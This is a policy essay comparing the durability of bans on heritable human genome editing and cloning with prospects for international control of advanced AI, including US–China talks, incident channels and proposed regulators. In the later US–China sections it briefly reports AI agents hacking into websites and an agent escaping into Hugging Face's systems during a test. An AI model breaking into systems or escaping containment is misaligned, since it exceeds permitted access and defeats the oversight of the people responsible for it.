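The ban on heritable editing has already faced a harder test. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed at a summit in Hong Kong that he had edited the genomes of twin girls (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He had used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm before fertilisation. A third child, from another couple, was born in 2019.

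He Jiankui broke several norms. China's health ministry had told fertility clinics in 2003 not to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 had called any clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. A Chinese court also found that He and his colleagues had forged the ethics approval that research on people requires. In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

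Detection failed in this case. Several American scientists knew about He's plans, and some urged him to stop, but none alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. The news came out only after the twins were born, when a journalist found the trial in a public register.

The norm survived, and China's rules became stronger. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. The health ministry called clinical use premature, and he did not go ahead. Cases like this, in which a capable scientist wanted to act and then held back, are the best evidence of a rule's effect, but this one is weaker evidence because no one knows whether he would otherwise have succeeded.

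The World Health Organization published a governance framework in July 2021, after a committee had worked on it for more than two years. The committee recommended a register of trials, a confidential way to report suspicious work, and cooperation against clinics that move to countries with weak rules. It also suggested that patent holders could attach ethical conditions to their licences. The WHO cannot force anyone to follow this advice, but a reporting channel might have helped the scientists who kept quiet about He Jiankui.

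Some patent holders already impose such conditions. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, where researchers developed newer editing tools, forbids licensees from using them for heritable changes, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Non-profit institutions don't need a written licence for their own research, so the condition mainly restricts companies.

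### More precise tools and new companies

In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted stronger laws, but also proposed denying money, academic rewards, equipment and materials to anyone who broke the moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). That November they asked funders and journal editors to refuse recognition to anyone who broke it (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). The organisations have a commercial reason to support the moratorium as well as an ethical one. Many of their members develop treatments that edit a patient's own cells without affecting descendants, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business.

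Their case rests heavily on safety, and the science is changing. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and early embryos repair such cuts badly. Base editing cuts only one strand and changes a single letter. In June 2026 two groups reported using it on donated human embryos. One group, at Columbia University, compared the two methods at the same places in the genome (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*). After CRISPR-Cas9, 17 of 48 tests failed to find the targeted stretch of DNA, possibly because the cell had lost it. After base editing, the targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells the team examined.

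The other group, in Cambridge, used base editing to find out what the gene NANOG does in the first days of life (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026, *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*). Neither group tried to start a pregnancy.

Both groups found changes in the wrong places and embryos that were mosaics, meaning that the edit had worked in some cells but not in others. At Columbia, seven of the nine embryos that the team checked cell by cell were mosaics. This makes it hard to test an embryo before implanting it, because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells. Suppose that the edit has failed in 20% of an embryo's cells and that the clinic tests five, chosen at random. The chance that all five look correctly edited is

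*0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.*

A third of such embryos would pass. In practice the clinic could not choose cells at random, because it takes them from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta.

When the study appeared in *Nature*, Stepan Jerabek said it aimed to understand how embryos repair DNA, not to develop a way to modify them (IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026)). The Hastings Center's essay on the news coverage, *Off Target*, warned that early publicity made the technique look safer and more inevitable than it was. Both points are fair, but investors can use the results whatever the scientists intended.

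At least two American companies are working towards clinical use. Origin Genomics, in New York, experiments on embryos from families with inherited diseases. It described itself at its launch as "solely focused on research", but NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* reports that its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the American ban. Preventive, in San Francisco, has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Two other start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, had closed by the spring of 2026. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society attributed the closures to money problems and internal conflict, which leaves open whether the stigma had deterred investors.

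These companies face laws against heritable editing in 70 countries, according to CNN's Katie Hunt in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*. The American ban is fragile. Each year for about a decade, Congress has added to its spending bills about 100 words that stop the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress could end the ban by leaving those words out.

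Medical demand for embryo editing is small. Tie points out that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases, but most couples at risk can use IVF to choose an embryo without the mutation. Editing would help most when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark reports an estimate of fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States, though sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of couples who would pass on sickle cell disease to all their children. Others want editing because IVF has given them few healthy embryos. Nicole Ezra, who had most of her large intestine removed at 13 because of an inherited condition, told NPR that she wanted biological children. She and her husband have invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos.

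Demand for embryo editing could grow if parents came to believe it would make their children taller or cleverer. Max Berry, who co-founded a biotechnology company, told a conference in California in 2025 that enhancement was the only real use for editing. Experts doubt that editing would do much for a trait like intelligence, which depends on many genes and on upbringing. But their doubts may not stop the market from growing, because clinics can sell treatments that do not work.

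In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the call for a ten-year moratorium in August 2026, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. If base editing or a later method becomes safe, supporters of the ban will have to defend it on the other two grounds alone, which they have not yet had to do.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

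Molecular biologists once agreed on a halt much faster than any UN body has. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while other work continued. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals.

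In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace most of the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

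No one is known to have violated the pause. It bound only a few people, who knew one another and had written the terms themselves, and it required little of them. They stopped a short list of experiments for months and could expect to resume most of them. The bans on cloning and heritable editing have lasted far longer and cover many more people, most of whom had no part in writing them.

The Asilomar conference did not restrain governments that wanted weapons. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building its secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering.

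### Would a ban on advanced AI hold?

The Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a pause about as short as the one before Asilomar, but none of the leading AI companies stopped training. They were competing for customers and investors, whereas Berg's colleagues were mostly academics with no product to sell. The letter also covered the companies' main work rather than a few peripheral experiments.

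Cloning and heritable editing have been difficult, unsafe and of interest to few people, but advanced AI already works well enough to sell, and armies want it. To deter a breach, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed the gain. If a clinic could make $1 million from a cloned baby and had a 20% chance of being caught, a penalty of just over $5 million would deter it. A fertility doctor could lose that much, along with a medical licence. For an AI company that could make $10 billion with the same chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $50 billion.

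Defenders of a ban can reply that law and stigma reduce demand. Parents do not ask for a service that no respectable doctor offers, and investors avoid a company that could not legally sell its product. If governments had licensed cloning clinics in 1998, there might be a cloning industry today with customers, lobbyists and a much better success rate. On this view, AI looks unstoppable partly because nobody banned it early on.

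This is a good argument for acting before an industry exists, and it applies to kinds of AI that nobody has built yet. It is weaker for today's AI industry, which already has customers and lobbyists. Stigma also has less effect on a military programme, whose staff work in secret and may see it as a patriotic duty.

He Jiankui's case also supports the defenders, because the ban held after he broke it. His colleagues condemned him, China tightened its law, and nobody has verified the birth of another gene-edited child since the third. Critics sometimes argue that a ban is worthless if one determined person can break it, but a norm can survive a breach if most people treat the offender as a criminal and not as a pioneer.

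How reassuring this is depends on how much harm a single breach can do. He Jiankui put three children at risk, and any harmful edits could spread only as fast as those children and their descendants had children of their own. Someone who broke a ban on a dangerous AI system could copy it thousands of times in a day. The ban on heritable editing did not stop the first offender, but a ban on superintelligence would have to if it is meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

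The comparison with AI works better for narrow prohibitions. A developer earns little from a model that will explain to anyone how to make a pathogen, and would face public disgrace for selling one. Like the cloning ban, a rule against releasing such a model would prohibit something companies hardly want to do, whereas a rule against training more capable models would stop them from making their next product.

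## Whether the United States, China and the AI companies would accept a regulator

Nearly all frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. A global regulator would therefore need the consent of both governments to stop companies from training their next model, and both governments want those models built. It would also need their consent for most of the milder rules it might set.

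The nuclear regime grew when the two superpowers both feared the spread of the bomb, expected to gain from stopping it, and together controlled most of the supply of nuclear fuel. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed only to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about accidents. Neither had accepted limits on its own AI development or visits from inspectors.

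### From New Delhi to Shenzhen

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Three months later Trump visited Beijing, where he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a fairly narrow aim, a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports.

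Xi came to Washington in September. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue, and the two governments then published almost identical summaries of their agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The dialogue exists to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two countries will establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The summaries use different names for the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), but the Chinese government kept calling it AI.

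Kratsios quickly set a limit on the talks, writing in a post that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The most specific result was on military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides had agreed "no major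 military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### What they left undefined

Bessent wants each country to be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models, but the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether it would include a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When Bessent outlined his plans on 10 November, he did not say whether the channel was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress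 on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, since it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. An official in Washington would first have to hear about the break-in from the company, but the agreement published in September does not oblige companies to tell even their own government. The official would then have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report, and reach somebody in Beijing with the authority to hold back a response.

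The military understanding is vaguer still. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Bessent said at one point that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and at another that they would be involved only in major operations. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first rule but possibly not the second. Compliance with either would be difficult to check, because a missile looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved the launch. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, an officer under pressure might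 approve whatever the machine recommended.

Trump has been similarly vague about the talks. He told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a "minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*).

### Do the two governments fear the same danger?

Both governments worry about criminals and terrorists using AI. In September, China's account of the talks said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*). This shared worry is the closest parallel to the superpowers' shared interest in the NPT.

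But neither superpower was making its nuclear weapons available to the public in 1968, whereas Chinese companies and some American ones let anyone download some of their most capable models. Both countries can easily endorse Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from criminals, but an agreement to do so would have to restrict those releases. That would burden China more, because its companies lead in open models.

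Loss of control is a harder subject. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" to watch. A government would have to believe that some models were too dangerous to train before it accepted a cap on training, and neither man said that here.

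Disagreement about the size of the risk can block a treaty even if everyone is honest and inspection is perfect. Say that a pause would cost each country $200 billion, that an AI catastrophe would cost it $20 trillion, and that the pause would halve the chance of one. A government that puts the chance at *p* gains from the pause when

*(p ÷ 2) × $20 trillion > $200 billion,*

which means when *p* is above 2%. A government that believes the chance is 4% should want the pause, and one that believes it is 1% should refuse. Better inspectors would not bring them together, because they disagree about the danger and not about who might cheat.

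American politicians and executives disagree among themselves too. Alexandr Wang, who helped propose MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The US government's position could therefore change with a new president or a bad enough accident, though ratifying a treaty would still require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

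### Why the leader has little reason to stop

After the September summit, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He said the United States was ahead of China by a year or more and was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He also suspected that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind.

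The United States thought much the same about its nuclear monopoly in 1946. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution believes that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. The same confidence makes limits less attractive, because a country that expects to win sees less to gain from an agreement that would keep it level with its rival. Bessent went further after Shenzhen and called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. If he is right, slowing those laboratories down would make the United States less safe.

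China would have its own objection, because a pause would leave it in second place even if both countries kept to it fully. China has not offered a pause. When its foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue in May, the spokesman said the two countries should promote the development of AI as well as improve its governance.

Access to advanced chips was meant to give China a reason to accept a regulator. Under Belfield's scheme, for example, China could buy them again if it accepted inspections. But the United States has been restricting access further. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Because the controls are already in place, the United States can still offer to lift them in return for inspections,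 but it can't use the threat of imposing them.

The offer may also be losing value. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, the United States has time to use this leverage, but it would have to value inspection more than keeping China short of chips.

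Trade disputes could interrupt the talks as well. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and officials prepared it through the same channels as the trade negotiations. This gives the dialogue powerful sponsors on both sides, but also ties it to a trade truce that expires in January. There is a precedent for halting safety talks over a separate dispute, since China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

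The United States and China may want different things from AI talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an earlier round in which China seemed to treat the meetings partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks. The Americans sent national security officials and concentrated on managing particular risks. A meeting that produced only goodwill could therefore satisfy China's aim but not the Americans'.

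### China's organisation and America's

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Membership has since grown to 37 and includes Brazil, Malaysia and Vietnam (The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*).

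WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi presented it as a response to the wishes of poorer countries. Guterres attended the launch and said every nation needed "a seat at the table". The aims China has publicised do not include licensing models, inspecting data centres or punishing members.

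China therefore supports global governance of AI in a way the United States does not, but its support for a cooperation body does not mean it would admit inspectors. WAICO might one day provide a forum for negotiating standards. A regulator built on it would begin with China but without the United States, the other leading AI power, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 and has 26 signatories. It aims to secure AI supply chains and make its members less dependent on China. The group is based on a political declaration that does not bind its members, and its purpose is to help them build AI, not to restrain them.

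The Standard compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but gives reasons to doubt the comparison. Kazakhstan has joined both groups. Australia and Singapore signed a Pax Silica declaration in November and discussed AI cooperation with Chinese leaders within days. Countries like these might help bring a common standard to both groups, but they are joining mainly for access to technology, so their membership is weak evidence of whether they would accept limits.

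### The Nordic call and the UN panel

The Finnish and Norwegian leaders' appeal in September comes much closer to proposing a regulator, since their institution would set standards and enable verification. However, they asked UN members only to explore the idea, and neither country has a leading AI developer that the institution could inspect. More than 20 governments urged binding safety measures that month, but they had the same problem because neither the United States nor China supported them.

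Small countries can still start the push for international rules. Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons a decade before the NPT opened for signature, and the General Assembly adopted a version of it in 1961. The superpowers drafted the treaty only when it suited them, but Ireland had already proposed the idea.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. The panel publishes a yearly report on the evidence about AI's risks, opportunities and effects, which the founding resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no right to enter a data centre or see a company's unreleased model. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

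In the example of the pause, a trusted panel could do more good than an inspector, because it might bring a government that estimates the risk at 1% closer to one that estimates it at 4%. The panel would have to rely largely on published evidence, though the most alarming evidence would probably come from inside the companies. A government that opposed the panel from the start also may not trust its conclusions.

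### What the companies want

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. It addressed no other government, and the signatories could not commit their employers to anything.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In November he set out legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require American frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model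 to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible in general. If outside testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.25% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up with $100 million.

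Defenders can reply that a start-up of that size does not usually train frontier models, so the law need not apply to it. The waiting period and the government's power to block training would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. This is a good answer to the claim that the plan exists only to protect the leaders. It is a weaker answer to the concern that the leaders could later capture the regulator, because officials would still need those companies' experts to help design the tests. Congress could reduce that danger by explicitly exempting smaller developers and paying for government testers.

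Trump's worry about China also applies to a national law. If an American company trained two such models a year and waited 60 to 90 days each time, it would lose 120 to 180 days, or up to half of a one-year lead, if Chinese developers did not slow down. The true loss would be smaller, because human researchers could keep working during the wait. But the law would become harder to defend in Washington each year unless China adopted something similar. So even a modest domestic rule creates some demand for an international one.

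| Initiative | National or international | What it does or would do | Can it inspect AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | International, two countries | Exchange views and warnings | No |
| WAICO | International, without the United States | Promote cooperation and governance | No such power announced |
| Pax Silica | International, led by the United States | Secure supply chains | No |
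| Finnish and Norwegian call | International, through the UN | Explore an institution for standards and verification | Not yet, as it is only a proposal |
| UN scientific panel | International | Report on the evidence | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Asks one government to support an international effort | Develop tools for pacing AI development | No |
| Amodei's plan | National | Test models, delay some and block risky training | Yes, inside the United States |

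The only purely national plan in the table has the strongest powers. Building a regime from the national level up is sensible in principle, since Belfield's inspectorate and the certification scheme both start with national regulators, but the American government has not adopted the plan.

### Could a hotline grow into inspection?

Supporters of the incident channel can point to the Cold War. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers in October 1962, and the following June they agreed to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A 1971 agreement required each to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The first limits on long-range missiles followed in 1972.

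The dates do not prove that talks led to arms limits, because fear after the Cuban missile crisis and the growing equality between the two arsenals could have produced both. The superpowers also did not accept regular inspections of missile sites until 1987, 24 years after the hotline.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a better example of a channel becoming part of an inspection system. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open one in each capital, staffed around the clock, to exchange messages in an agreed format. Three months later they signed a treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles, and they used the centres to send the notices it required, including notices of inspections. The centres made inspections easier to run once the leaders had decided to have them, but they did not persuade anyone to accept inspectors.

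An AI channel could be useful in the same way if the two governments gave it permanent staff and a list of reportable incidents. The next step might be to compare safety tests. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries used the same tests, they could later exchange results and eventually let each other's experts watch. Comparing methods carries little risk, but letting a rival's experts watch a test of an unreleased model would be a large step further because it might reveal what the model can do.

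A hotline cannot replace inspection, because each government decides what to report. Suppose an American company's agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power grid. Admitting it would do Washington 10 units of harm through embarrassment, and a mistaken Chinese retaliation would do 100. If there is a 30% chance that China will find the break-in and take it for an attack, the expected harm from silence is 30, and Washington is better off calling. If the agent did something that China has only a 5% chance of discovering, the expected harm is 5, and Washington is better off saying nothing. A hotline therefore works best for accidents that the other side would probably notice. It works worst for a secret training run, which the government that ordered it wants to hide.

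The channel could even delay inspection if leaders treated it as proof that they had dealt with the problem. It also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. But the September summit produced a promise of a memorandum on military crisis communications, as well as the AI channel. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such working arrangements could make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Weekly contact between staff would probably be harder to cut off than calls between ministers, though Beijing could order its staff to stop too.

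### How unlikely is a treaty?

Chan thinks that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The evidence from 2026 supports his view. The American government opposes global regulation in principle, both countries are racing to build better models, and they have not yet defined what counts as an incident, let alone a violation.

Those who want more cooperation mostly accept this forecast but argue for smaller steps that could matter before any treaty. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say that the two governments need to talk regularly. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, fear that rivalry will overshadow the dialogue but think recent accidents have made dialogue more necessary. They cite an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into Hugging Face's systems during a test.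 An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agent, which both countries had an interest in stopping regardless of which was ahead in AI.

People who still hope for a treaty can answer that forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks with the United States on medium-range missiles in Europe. An analyst could reasonably have called a treaty very unlikely that winter, but four years later the two countries signed one that let each inspect the other's missile sites.

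The main change in between was in Moscow, where Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985 and wanted to spend less on the arms race. The missiles had hardly changed by the time he was ready to negotiate. AI models may change a great deal in four years, so a treaty that took as long might have to govern systems its first negotiators had not imagined.
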